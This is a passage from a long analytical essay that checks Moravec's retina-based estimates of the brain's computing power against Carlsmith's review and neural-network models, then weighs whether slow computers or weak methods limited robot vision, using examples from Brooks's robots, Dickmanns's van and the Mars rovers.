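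Moravec explained in 2004 that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons and then by volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. But by his own counts the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a factor of 1,000, which would have given one trillion calculations a second instead of ten trillion.

Moravec may have chosen 10,000 as a compromise. By his figures, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so 10,000 is ten times the first figure and a tenth of the second. Carlsmith quotes a remark from *Mind Children* that the retina's neurons are "smaller and more tightly packed than average", which would be a reason to go above the neuron count. Alternatively, Moravec may have left out the light-sensitive cells when counting the retina's neurons. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor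 Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), one of Carlsmith's interviews, the Stanford neurobiologist put the retina's other neurons at something like 10 million. The brain has 10,000 times as many. A compromise seems more likely, because Moravec would have had little reason to mention tight packing if he had simply counted neurons.

### How large is a retina?

The volume ratio of 100,000 is also questionable, because Moravec's own figures for the retina suggest lower ratios. In 1998 he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At the upper limit of that size, its volume is 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is only 30,000 times as large. In 2000 he described a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which makes the ratio nearly 50,000 if the patch is round. Carlsmith reports that Moravec later gave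 the retina's weight as 0.02 grams, for a ratio of 75,000.

All these retinas seem too small. A human eye is about 24 millimetres across, and the retina lines roughly two-thirds of the inside, or about 1,100 square millimetres. Carlsmith cites an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres from Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who has written on computing in biology. The retina's volume would then be about 0.18 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be about 8,000 times as large. (Sarpeshkar's own ratio is about 4,000, but he gave the retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres, which is more than the surface of the whole eyeball.)

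With a ratio of 8,000, scaling by volume gives 8 million MIPS for the brain, close to the 1988 figure of 10 million. The correction also weakens Moravec's reason for changing methods. By his figures, the retina has 100 times as many neurons per cubic centimetre as the brain, but with the larger retina the ratio is only eight.

### Neurons, volume or connections

The choice between neurons and volume still matters, because some parts of the brain have far more neurons for their size than others. Carlsmith gives the example of the cerebellum, which is important for controlling movement. It has about 69 billion neurons, 80 percent of the brain's total, in 10 percent of its mass. The cerebellum therefore accounts for four-fifths of the estimate if every neuron needs the same amount of computing, but a tenth if every gram does.

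Neuron density also differs between species. According to *Neurons And Intelligence*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, a milligram of brain contains about 7,000 neurons in elephants, 25,000 in humans and up to 200,000 in birds. In 2000, Moravec used a conversion rate of 50,000 MIPS per gram, which would assign the same computing power to a gram of elephant brain as to a gram of bird brain with nearly 30 times as many neurons.

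Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 paper, objected to comparing the retina and brain by volume because the two tissues are built differently, and preferred to count neurons. In Carlsmith's account, Moravec replied that evolution can produce either two small neurons or one large one with the same energy and material. On this view, the amount of tissue is a better guide to computing than the number of cells, though neither man had a measurement that could settle the question. Moravec's 1998 figures imply that an average neuron in the brain is equivalent to 1,000 instructions a second and one in the retina to only 10.

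Carlsmith also considered scaling by energy use, which gives a factor of about 4,000, and by synapses, the connections between neurons. The retina has about a billion synapses and the brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which gives a factor of 100,000 to a million. Moravec's 100,000 may therefore be too high as a ratio of volumes but reasonable if the amount of computing depends on the number of synapses.

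The table shows how the 1998 result of 100 million MIPS changes when one assumption changes. The last row uses Moravec's (1998) remark in *Power and Presence* that a general-purpose computer may need ten times the resources of a machine specialised for one task.

| Assumption | Value in 1998 | Alternative | Whole brain, in millions of MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a second | 10 | 50, the limit for noticing flicker | 500 |
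| Reports a second | 10 | 100, as Merkle assumed | 1,000 |
| Instructions per detection | 100 | 9, as in the Cart's interest operator | 9 |
| Instructions per detection | 100 | 300, or "a few hundred" | 300 |
| Brain compared with retina | 100,000 | 1,000, by neurons | 1 |
| Brain compared with retina | 100,000 | 4,000, by energy use | 4 |
| Brain compared with retina | 100,000 | 8,000, by corrected volume | 8 |
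| Brain compared with retina | 100,000 | 1,000,000, by synapses | 1,000 |
| Kind of machine | general-purpose | specialised | 10 |

The scaling factor matters most, since it alone can change the estimate by a factor of a thousand. Together, the lowest values for a general-purpose machine put the brain at 90,000 MIPS, and the highest put it at 30 billion. In 2000, Moravec called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation", which seems fair.

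### What else the retina computes

Moravec counted only edge and motion detections, but neuroscientists have found that the retina does more. He wrote that it has five kinds of neuron, but these are broad classes that contain many types. Kolb (2003) lists one to four types of horizontal cell, 11 of bipolar cell and 22 to 30 of amacrine cell, depending on the species. Humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell.

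Carlsmith lists several computations that Moravec's 1,000 MIPS estimate leaves out. Ganglion cells can respond ahead of a moving object's image, which compensates for the delay in detecting light. Some ganglion cells also signal when an expected flash is missing after a regular series. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day and can suppress signals while the eye jumps from one point to another.

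These findings raise the estimate less than the number of cell types might suggest. All the ganglion cell types share the same million fibres, so 20 types would average 50,000 each. The optic nerve then carries something like 20 coarse pictures, each showing a different property of the scene, instead of one picture with a million points. The number of outputs stays the same, so the estimate rises only if an average output takes more than 100 instructions to compute.

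At least one of the extra functions seems to need little computing. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, Meister, who studies the retina at Caltech, said a model with three variables gets adaptation to light about 80 percent right. He expected the ordinary processing of images to account for most of the computing in a working model.

### Networks that predict the retina's signals

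Researchers can now also test Moravec's estimate of 100 instructions by showing pictures to a retina, recording when its ganglion cells fire, and training a neural network to predict the recordings. Baccus and his colleagues built such a network and calculated how much computation it needs. Its input is the last 40 frames of a 50-by-50-pixel film, with 10 milliseconds per frame.

| Part of the network | Units | Weights per unit | Operations every 10 milliseconds |
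|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 10,368 | 9,000 | 187 million |
| Second layer | 5,408 | 968 | 10.5 million |
| Output for one ganglion cell | 1 | 5,408 | 0.01 million |

Each weight takes a multiplication and an addition. With 100 time steps a second, the network performs about 20 billion operations a second to predict one cell. Predicting more cells adds little computation, because they can all use the first two layers. By Open Philanthropy's figures, 2,500 cells would take 22.4 billion operations a second, or about 9 million each, whereas Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions a second per fibre. If a million cells each needed 9 million operations a second, the whole retina would need 9 million MIPS instead of Moravec's 1,000.

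Updating 100 times a second instead of ten explains a factor of ten. The remaining factor of about 900 comes from the work for each update, mostly in the first layer, where every unit reprocesses the last 0.4 seconds of film every 10 milliseconds. If each unit's filter could be split into a spatial pattern and a time course, the unit would need 265 multiplications instead of 9,000. For 2,500 cells, this would cut the network's total to about a fifth. Such a split doesn't work for filters that respond to movement in one direction, but it shows how much the amount of computation depends on the network's design. Baccus thought that adding some of the retina's nonlinear mechanisms would probably allow a simpler model.

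Carlsmith found another reason to suspect that the retina network is larger than necessary. EfficientNet-B2, a network that recognises objects, takes colour pictures of about 224 by 224 pixels, 20 times as many pixels as the retina network takes. At ten pictures a second, it needs about 10 billion operations a second, half as many as the retina network needs. It presumably does some of what a retina does, such as detecting edges, and much that a retina can't do.

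Even these large networks don't fully reproduce the retina. Their predictions match a cell's responses about 85 to 90 percent as well as the cell's responses to repeated showings of the same stimulus match each other. Baccus's laboratory had hardly tested the network in dim light or with sudden changes in brightness, and had not checked whether it reproduced the way cells fire together. Baccus also pointed out that a model could miss a tiger hiding in the bushes and still score almost as well, since the tiger may affect only a small part of the signal.

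Estimates for the retina now cover a very wide range.

| Basis | Operations a second for the whole retina | Compared with Moravec |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detections | 1 billion | 1 |
| Sarpeshkar's count, one multiplication per synapse 12 times a second | at least 10 billion | 10 |
| The network of Baccus and his colleagues | 10 trillion | 10,000 |
| A network by Batty and colleagues, trained on primate cells | 100 trillion | 100,000 |

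The two network figures are Carlsmith's rounded estimates, and he was very unsure how to scale such networks up to a whole retina. He was surprised by how far they were from Moravec's estimate and doubted that the functions Moravec had omitted could explain the gap. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the researchers he consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. So 1,000 MIPS seems about right for detecting edges and motion. A program that could replace the retina would probably need more, and Sarpeshkar's factor of ten is easier to believe than the factors of 10,000 or more based on the networks.

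### Does the cortex work like the retina?

To scale up from the retina to the whole brain, Moravec had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per unit of tissue as the retina. He wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) that most of the brain remains mysterious, but that all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system, which is an impression rather than a measurement.

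The cortex differs from the retina in ways that could make it harder to imitate. In Open Philanthropy's interview, Baccus said that a neuron in the cortex can have tens of thousands of inputs. Signals in the retina flow mostly in one direction, whereas regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to one another. This feedback might make timing matter to within a millisecond, and models that average over 10 milliseconds would then fail. Baccus expected that programmers could track timing without simulating each cell's chemistry. A program would also have to imitate learning, which changes the cortex more than the retina.

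Other differences would make the estimate too high. Moravec argued that vision matters so much for survival that evolution has probably packed more computing into the retina than into average nervous tissue. Meister told Carlsmith that there is nothing particularly simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred types of cell. He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit for the brain, and he expected a computer to need less because the brain uses many unreliable neurons to represent a quantity that a computer can store as one number. Similarly, Carlsmith cites research in which the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons varied in only about ten independent ways.

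When Carlsmith asked whether a neuron in the cortex would take about as much computing to model as one in the retina, Baccus answered "maybe". He thought a comparison by volume might work. So researchers who know the retina well consider Moravec's method reasonable but can't say how accurate it is.

### Programs and simulations

Some estimates of the brain's computing power are far higher than Moravec's because he estimated only what an efficient program would need to do the same job as the brain. His 1998 figures equate one neuron with 1,000 instructions per second. He wrote that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind programs that replace groups of about a thousand neurons.

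Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, counted events at the connections between neurons instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 20,000 trillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's later figure. The difference is even larger for insects. Sejnowski and Churchland (1993), in *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience*, estimated that a bee's brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, the same figure Moravec had given for a human brain in 1988. A bee has about a million neurons, so Moravec's later method, at 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, would give about a billion a second, 10,000 times less.

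Carlsmith uses a computer chip to show how counting parts can mislead. Nvidia's V100 graphics processor has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume each transistor performs one operation per cycle, for a total of 20 billion billion operations a second. The chip actually performs about 100 trillion useful operations a second, so that estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

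This supports Moravec's decision to start from a function and estimate the computing power it needs. But he could do this only for the retina, where he knew which functions to program. He had no list of functions for the rest of the brain, so the efficient programs in his estimate are hypothetical. If no efficient program can do some of the brain's work, his figure is too low for that part, and the only way left to estimate it is to count neurons and connections.

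Carlsmith gave the retina method less weight than a count of neural events, which suggested that between 10 trillion and 100,000 trillion operations a second would be enough for the whole brain. He thought it more likely than not that 1,000 trillion would be enough, ten times Moravec's 1998 figure of 100 trillion. He put the chance that the brain's tasks require more than a billion trillion at under 10 percent. Moravec's 1998 figure lies well inside the range from the neural count, and his figure of 10 trillion lies at its lower edge, but this is only weak support for his estimates because the range spans a factor of 10,000.

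Moravec offered his own check, based on memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so a computer with that much memory would run at 100 million MIPS. But by his own account, computers have this ratio because people like machines that can run through their memory in about a second. That preference is weak evidence of how fast a brain computes, and the byte per synapse was a guess.

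### The cost of seeing with current programs

Edge detection is one of the least demanding parts of vision, so a robot builder can infer little from the 1,000 MIPS figure about what a whole vision system needs. The next table compares several tasks, all at ten pictures or steps a second. Its first row is for the Sobel operator, a standard edge detector that takes about 17 arithmetic operations per pixel. The figures for the two object-recognition networks are Carlsmith's.

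| Task | Program | Operations per picture or step | MIPS at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting edges, 224 by 224 pixels | Sobel operator | 0.9 million | 9 |
| Detecting edges and motion, same size | Moravec's 100 instructions per pixel | 5 million | 50 |
| Working out a robot's own movement and route | FIDO, 1984 | 30–60 million | 300–600 |
| Mapping a room in three dimensions | Moravec's grid program, 1996 | 190–370 million | 1,900–3,700 |
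| Recognising an object | EfficientNet-B2 | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Recognising an object | ResNet-152 | 10 billion | 100,000 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The robot programs used pictures of other sizes, and their figures include instructions for moving data around, while the networks' figures count only arithmetic. Both networks date from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones may do the same job with less computing. Even so, recognising an object takes about 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing as finding the edges in a picture of the same size. Self-localisation, in which a robot works out where it is, takes an amount in between, because a program can do it using only a few dozen features of the picture.

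Moravec had expected some visual tasks to need more computing power than others. His 1998 paper matched speeds to tasks, with 1 MIPS for tracking a white line, 100 for following a road, 1,000 for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 for finding objects in clutter. He based the last figure on programs that ran for about an hour at 10 MIPS, executing about 36 billion instructions. At 10,000 MIPS they would take about 3.6 seconds. The recognition networks need 1 to 10 billion operations per picture, so his figure was of the right order, although naming an object is a different task from locating it in three dimensions.

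The networks also allow a rough test of the estimate for the brain. They use about 20,000 to 200,000 operations per pixel, so processing a million pixels ten times a second would take 200,000 to 2 million MIPS. If the visual cortex is a tenth of the brain, as Moravec assumed in 1978, his later estimates give it 1 million MIPS (1988) or 10 million (1998). Object recognition at the full resolution of the optic nerve would therefore need less than the 1998 figure, and perhaps less than the 1988 one. But the visual cortex also handles depth, movement and much else, so either figure could still be too low. Carlsmith similarly took his own comparison with the visual cortex as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

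Processors now reach the speeds Moravec assigned to a whole brain. The V100's 100 trillion operations a second equal his 1998 figure, and Carlsmith put the processor's price at about $10,000 in 2020. Nvidia rates the Jetson AGX Orin, the onboard computer of the Unitree G1 humanoid in *PASSAGE*, at up to 275 trillion low-precision operations a second. These are peak rates for the arithmetic neural networks use, and a vision program may achieve only a fraction of them.

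Moravec's estimates also leave out the computing needed to develop the program. By Carlsmith's figures, training ResNet-152 took about 10 billion billion operations, a billion times as many as recognising one picture. A computer of 1,000 MIPS, Moravec's equivalent of a retina, would have needed more than 300 years to do it. In 1998 Moravec expected manufacturers to train robot programs on central computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, and then copy the results into every robot. A computer 1,000 times as fast as the 1,000 MIPS machine would have finished the training in about four months.

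## Whether slow computers or weak methods held robot vision back

Moravec blamed slow computers for the slow progress of robot vision. His explanation combines three separate claims: vision could not run in real time on a computer of about 1 MIPS, slow machines kept researchers from trying enough ideas, and, most boldly, methods researchers already knew would work with enough computing power. McCarthy allowed that faster computers might be part of the shortest path forward, but he denied that anyone already knew the methods.

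Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vision could not run in real time at 1 MIPS | the same program keeps up with a robot once it has a faster computer | a robot steers by camera in real time at about 1 MIPS |
| Slow machines starved research of experiments | progress speeds up when tests become quicker | progress continues while computers stay the same |
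| Known methods needed only more power | an old method succeeds once it has more computing time | it makes the same mistakes however long it runs |

### Twenty years at about 1 MIPS

Moravec observed in 2000 that the computers available to research robots had stayed at about 1 MIPS for decades. From about 1990 these computers passed 10 and then 100 MIPS, and they reached 1,000 by 2000. Robots improved over the same decade. In the early 1990s, robots with 10 MIPS computers mapped corridors in two dimensions. By the middle of the decade, the best robots had 100 MIPS and could sometimes navigate office hallways for days without getting lost.

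Computing became cheaper throughout the long standstill, but the machines used for artificial intelligence research got little faster. According to Moravec, artificial intelligence programs of the early 1960s ran on the supercomputers of the day. The field's promise faded in the 1970s, so its researchers kept their old machines while the weapons laboratories bought new ones. In the 1980s, laboratories replaced departmental computers with smaller project computers and then with workstations. Each generation was cheaper than the one before but about as fast. Moravec recalled in 2004 that 1 MIPS had cost about a million dollars in the 1970s and tens of thousands by the mid-1980s.

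Individual researchers did gain computing power during the standstill. Moravec estimated in 1976 that time-sharing left each user about a tenth of a PDP-10. Someone who later had a 1 MIPS workstation to themselves had perhaps ten times as much computing power as before, although the workstation was no faster than a PDP-10.

Moravec concluded that robots improved after 1990 because their computers did. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with others. In *Computer Vision on Mars*, Matthies, Maimone and colleagues (2007) credited the progress of the 1990s to better three-dimensional sensors as well as more powerful computing. Many of the robots that mapped offices used laser rangefinders, which measure distance directly, so the computer did not have to do stereo matching. More funding was also available, because the US defence research agency DARPA had started large programs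 in computing and robot vehicles in the 1980s. These paid for new machines and for people to program them.

Methods also improved before the computers did. Moravec's first occupancy grids outperformed his stereo programs on the same 1 MIPS VAX. Changing only the computer or only the program is a better test than comparing the dates when each improved. Robots built outside Moravec's laboratory allow some comparisons of both kinds.

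### Brooks's robots without maps

Rodney Brooks, who had helped with the Cart, drew a different lesson from it. At MIT in the 1980s he argued that a robot doesn't need a detailed model of its surroundings, because it can sense them again whenever it has to act. His robots ran many small programs side by side, each connecting a few sensors to a few motors. A program for a more ambitious task could override one for a simpler task.

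Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed about a kilogram, climbed over rough ground and followed people by detecting their body heat. It ran on four 8-bit microprocessors. Another robot, Herbert, used 24 slow 8-bit processors and wandered around offices collecting drink cans. The program for a pair of toy cars called Tom and Jerry fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

These machines reacted immediately, while the Cart stood still for 10 to 15 minutes before each move. They are good evidence that slow computers didn't prevent robots from moving around in real time, but much weaker evidence about vision. Genghis had no camera, and Herbert avoided obstacles with infrared sensors and found cans with a stripe of laser light. A heat sensor gives a program one number to process, whereas each of the Cart's pictures had about 61,000 pixels. The Cart also had to plan a route around obstacles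 to a distant point, which these robots didn't have to do.

Moravec's remarks in 2000 about commercial robots suggest how he might have answered Brooks. He compared robots with 10 MIPS to insects, and thought that much computing power was just enough to follow a few landmarks that a person had chosen for each part of a route. A blocked corridor or a shifted bar code could easily confuse these robots. Customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner. In his experience, customers wanted at least six months between mistakes. Insects can get by with simple reactions partly because they "routinely take lethal risks". This is a reasonable objection to using insect-like robots as unsupervised cleaners or couriers, but it concerns reliability, and some of the robots he described ran for years on fixed routes without a fault.

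### Dickmanns's van

The robot van built by Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich is stronger counter-evidence, because it steered by camera. The group fitted VaMoRs, a five-tonne Mercedes van, with cameras and computer-controlled steering, brakes and throttle. In 1987 the van reached 96 kilometres an hour on an empty stretch of autobahn. Its vision computer used Intel 8086 microprocessors in parallel, each capable of less than 1 MIPS.

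The program kept a small numerical model of the road's curvature and the van's speed, heading and position in the lane. It used this model to predict where the edges of the lane should appear in the next picture, and searched only small windows around those places. It then corrected the model using the differences between the predicted and observed edges. A method called a Kalman filter set the size of each correction according to how reliable the prediction and the measurement were.

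A rough calculation shows why so little computing was enough. If the program examines six windows of 32 by 32 pixels ten times a second, it processes about 61,000 pixels a second, less than a tenth of what full pictures of 256 by 256 pixels would require at the same rate. Six processors of half a MIPS each could spend almost 50 instructions on every pixel in the windows.

Schmidt's line follower had also predicted where to look, but it moved at 0.8 miles per hour. The VaMoRs van was about 75 times as fast with perhaps ten times the computing power, so most of the gain probably came from the motion model and better equipment. VaMoRs is a counterexample to the broad claim that 1980s computers could not run vision in real time. It also suggests that Moravec's 2004 account was too simple, since he listed driving long distances fast among the things that were "impossible dreams" before computers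 improved in the 1990s.

However, a motorway is much easier to model than a room. Its lanes have a standard width, its curves are gentle, and a few numbers describe everything the van needs to stay in its lane. In the Cart's room, an obstacle could have any shape and stand anywhere, so the program had no prediction to narrow its first search. It also had to measure distances to objects it had never seen. FIDO later used predictions to speed up its matching, but only for features it had already found.

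American road vehicles progressed similarly. Matthies and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, a converted van with its computers on board, followed roads at up to 28 kilometres an hour by the end of the 1980s. In 1995 a later Navlab travelled 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego and steered itself for 98.2 percent of the way. Faster computers may well have helped with the longer trip, but the basic task of following a road by camera was already possible by then.

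### Stereo for every pixel

Navigation on open ground is more like the Cart's problem, since the robot has no lane to follow. Around 1990, a test vehicle called Robby, built by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds NASA's Mars rovers, became the first robot to cross open country by stereo vision. Its program produced a grid of 64 by 60 distances every two seconds, or up to 1,920 a second, while FIDO measured only a few dozen per step.

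Robby's main processor was a Motorola 68020, the same type as in the Sun 3 workstation that took 8.5 seconds to run one step of FIDO, so a large part of the gain came from other changes. Robby had extra hardware to filter the pictures, and its program used low-resolution images and compared patches more efficiently. Comparing two patches of 7 by 7 pixels directly takes 49 squared differences, but a program that keeps running totals needs only one new squared difference per position, plus about four additions and subtractions.

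The techniques behind Robby's method were already familiar. Schmidt had used running totals to find a white line, and the Cart's correlator had compared patches of brightness. JPL's program applied these techniques to every pixel of a small image instead of 30 selected features, and its success turned stereo research away from matching edges, according to Matthies and colleagues. Extra computing did help a familiar method work, which supports a modest form of Moravec's boldest claim, but the running totals also reduced the amount of computing the method needed.

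In the following years, computers increased the detail and speed of robot vision. A DARPA vehicle drove itself off-road for up to 2 kilometres at 8 kilometres an hour, using stereo images of 256 by 45 pixels processed about 1.3 times a second. Carnegie Mellon then built a special machine that produced a 256 by 240 grid of distances 30 times a second. By 1997 the roboticist Kurt Konolige had shown that ordinary microprocessors and signal processors could do a similar job at up to the same rate, and researchers began to lose interest in special hardware.

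### Visual odometry on Spirit and Opportunity

The Mars rovers come closer to a controlled experiment. One laboratory built them all for the same kind of terrain, and most of them estimated their own motion with descendants of the Cart's method. Their computers were also unusually slow for their time, because a processor on Mars has to survive radiation.

Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004 with 20 MHz processors. In *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, Maimone, Cheng and Matthies describe a program that followed the same main steps as the Cart's and compared patches with the same formula. Matthies contributed the more exact model of uncertainty, which he had developed at Carnegie Mellon.

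Each step took an average of 150 seconds on Mars and allowed the rover to move at most 75 centimetres. The Cart also drove 75 centimetres between stops, for a similar reason. Spirit covered about 10 metres an hour in this mode, two to three times the Cart's speed.

Matthies and colleagues also ran essentially the same algorithm on a desktop computer.

| Computer | Features | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
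| Rover's 20 MHz processor, with all its other software running | about 100 | 150 seconds |
| The same processor with nothing else running | about 100 | 21 seconds |
| 3.6 GHz Pentium 4 | 266 | 0.07 seconds |

The Pentium was about 300 times as fast as the rover's processor with nothing else running. It also handled more features and larger pictures, and produced a dense stereo map at the same time. Its clock ran 180 times as fast, and the rest of the gain probably came from hardware the rover lacked, such as circuits for floating-point arithmetic and a larger cache. At 15 steps a second, this descendant of the Cart's visual odometry could run in real time. The comparison is the clearest evidence for Moravec's first claim, at least for this family of methods, because the faster computer ran nearly the same algorithm.

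A processor's rated speed can be misleading when programs share the processor. The rover's other software slowed visual odometry from 21 seconds to 150, much as other users had slowed the programs on the PDP-10.

Better algorithms did not reduce the computing required between 1984 and 2004. If the rover's processor executed about one instruction per cycle, its 21 seconds correspond to 420 million instructions, whereas FIDO needed 30 to 60 million for a whole step. The newer program used the extra instructions to track more features and check them more thoroughly. In tests on Earth, its estimate of the final position was usually off by 1 to 2.5 percent of the distance travelled. FIDO's vision had underestimated distances by about 20 percent, although much of that was probably a calibration error.

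### The cost of leaving vision off

Because visual odometry was so slow, the rovers' drivers used it only where they expected trouble, such as on steep slopes. Opportunity was driving without it in 2005 when it ran into a sand ripple. Its wheels turned far enough to cover 50 metres, but the rover moved only 2 metres and its wheels were nearly buried. It took five weeks to get out. Slow computing clearly did harm in this case, because the rover already had a working method that could have detected the problem, but it was too slow to leave on. Maimone and colleagues report that the drivers then began using it for short, regular checks.

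A slow processor could still perform a narrow visual task in real time. As each rover descended to Mars, a program compared three pictures of the ground to measure how fast the wind was carrying the lander sideways. It used Moravec's correlator and could track only two features per pair of pictures in the time available. The calculation used about 40 percent of the processor's time and took just under 14 seconds, during which the lander fell more than a kilometre. For Spirit, the program predicted a sideways speed of 23.5 metres a second at landing, near the limit the airbags could withstand. The lander fired its rockets and reduced the speed to 11 metres a second.

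Like Dickmanns's program, this one needed very few numbers from its pictures, because the lander's other instruments already measured its height and rotation. So vision was possible below 1 MIPS. The speed a robot needed depended on how much information it had to get from the pictures and how much it already had.

### Faster chips and better programs on later rovers

Curiosity landed in 2012 with a 133 MHz processor. *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) rates this processor at 266 MIPS, about half of which went to routine work unrelated to navigation. In *Curiouser and Curiouser*, Maimone reported that visual odometry took under 40 seconds per step, and attributed this speed to both the faster chip and a revised algorithm.

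The running times don't cleanly separate the effect of faster computers from that of better methods. If speed had risen in proportion to the clock, the old program's 150 seconds would have fallen to about 23 without any change to the algorithm. But the revised program also failed less often. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, counted 94 failures in 20,682 attempts, or one in 220, whereas Spirit and Opportunity's program had failed about once in 22. Differences in terrain and driving could explain part of this improvement, but a faster clock alone would not make a program find more correct matches.

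The next rover, Perseverance, has the same main processor as Curiosity, so comparing the two is especially useful. Perseverance also has a second processor of that type and an FPGA, which does much of the image processing.

| Robot | Main processor | Vision processing per step | Metres per hour, measuring its motion and avoiding obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 1979 | KL-10, 1.8 MIPS | 10 to 15 minutes for the whole step | 3–5 |
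| Curiosity, 2012 | 133 MHz, 266 MIPS | under 40 seconds for visual odometry alone | 11 |
| Perseverance, 2021 | same as Curiosity's, with an FPGA | a few seconds for visual odometry and stereo | about 110 |

Curiosity averages 46 metres an hour with visual odometry alone and reaches 103 without any vision. It rarely uses visual odometry together with its other vision function, because the combination is so slow. Perseverance drives itself as fast as Curiosity drives without vision.

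JPL's *Mobility*, a web page about the rover, attributes the tenfold gain to three changes. The FPGA system does calculations in a few seconds that would take the main processor about a minute. Wider-angle cameras cover the ground ahead in one pair of pictures, whereas Curiosity has to turn its cameras in three directions. Perseverance also computes while it drives, but Curiosity was designed to stop and compute before each move.

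The FPGA and the overlapping of driving with computing each roughly double Perseverance's speed. At 110 metres an hour, the rover takes 33 seconds per metre, of which at least 24 are driving time. If its main processor did the image processing instead of the FPGA, a one-metre step would take at least a minute even if the rover computed while driving, which would limit its speed to 60 metres an hour. McHenry and colleagues estimated that the speed would fall by more than half if the rover kept the FPGA but stopped to compute.

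Without either of them, a step would take about 84 seconds, or slightly longer with route planning. Curiosity takes almost 320 seconds per metre. Much of the difference must come from the cameras and from moves sometimes as short as half a metre. Taking pictures had slowed the Cart, too.

Earlier hardware improvements did not always make the rovers faster. Maimone (2021) reports in *Evolution of Mars Rover Surface Navigation Autonomy* that Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity all pause for about 120 seconds before each obstacle-avoiding step, although Curiosity's clock runs more than six times as fast. Curiosity's designers used the additional power to process about four times as many stereo pixels per step.

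### A software change on the same chip

Curiosity's engineers have since written a program that lets the rover process the pictures for visual odometry while it drives. *Visual Odometry Thinking While Driving*, by Maimone, Patel and colleagues, reports that the program increased the rover's speed in tests from 52.9 to 83.2 metres an hour. This saves 25 seconds per metre, almost exactly the time the rover takes to drive a metre. However, the rover may not detect that it is slipping until it has taken two steps instead of one.

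The chip did not change, so the gain came entirely from better software, but it would have been much smaller on a slower processor. Spirit needed about 20 seconds to drive 75 centimetres and 150 seconds to process the pictures, so doing both at once could have saved at most 12 percent of its time. The Cart would have gained almost nothing. Computing while driving is worthwhile only when the two take about equally long, which on Mars required faster chips.

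In February 2026, the Perseverance rover began correcting its own position on Mars, using a new program and much faster hardware. Visual odometry accumulates small errors, and on a long drive the rover's estimate of its position can be wrong by up to 35 metres. Previously, people on Earth had to correct it by matching the rover's pictures with pictures from orbit, which could take a day or more. The new program compares a panorama with an orbital map and finds the rover's position to within about 25 centimetres in two minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

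The program runs on a commercial processor of a type used in smartphones in the mid-2010s, which the rover originally carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. This processor is more than 100 times as fast as the rover's main computers, which would need over three hours for the same calculation if the running time rose in proportion. The faster hardware made this method practical, but someone still had to develop it. The team only began work on the program in 2023, two years after the processor reached Mars.

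### Whether faster computers meant more experiments

Moravec's second claim is harder to test, because nobody can count the ideas that researchers would have tried on a faster machine, but the size of later tests gives some indication. Before the rover could use its new positioning program, JPL tried it on pictures from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right position every time. Tests of the descent program used 1,913 sets of pictures from helicopter flights, as well as simulated landings. By comparison, Moravec completed three long runs and two short ones with the Cart.

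Suppose Moravec had stored pictures from 264 stops and reprocessed them after each change to his program. Excluding the time to capture pictures, the Cart's program took about 7 to 10 minutes per stop, so each test would have taken the KL-10 between 29 and 44 hours. With 28 quiet hours a week, he could have tested one version every week or two. A test on 1,913 sets of pictures would have taken two to three months. Large tests were possible in 1979, but each would have delayed testing the next idea by weeks. This supports the claim that slow machines restricted research, although it doesn't show that faster ones would have led to better ideas.

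Researchers could still run less demanding tests on a 1 MIPS machine, such as the reruns of saved pictures and the simulated moves at Carnegie Mellon. Brooks and Dickmanns chose tasks their computers could perform immediately, so they could see within seconds whether a change had worked, while Moravec sometimes had to wait hours.

The development of Curiosity's new driving software shows that experiments can be slow even with fast computers. Work began in 2015, but the first test on a full-size copy of the rover revealed a fault that the programmers couldn't reproduce in their simpler test software. The project stalled until 2019, when they got a more realistic simulator and soon located the fault. They then spent three years checking the program. Repairs closed the outdoor test area, so they continued in an indoor space about 3 metres by 9. Moravec had also lacked space in 1979, when his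 laboratory's new rooms were too small for the Cart.

### Whether known methods needed only more power

Some of the Cart's mistakes came from its method and would have happened on any computer. The clearest example is its pruning of false matches, which could fail if too many matches were wrong. Spirit and Opportunity's program added a better test, called RANSAC. It picked a few features at random, such as six, and calculated the motion from those alone. It then counted how many other features fitted that motion to within about half a pixel. After repeating this many times, it kept the motion that fitted the most features.

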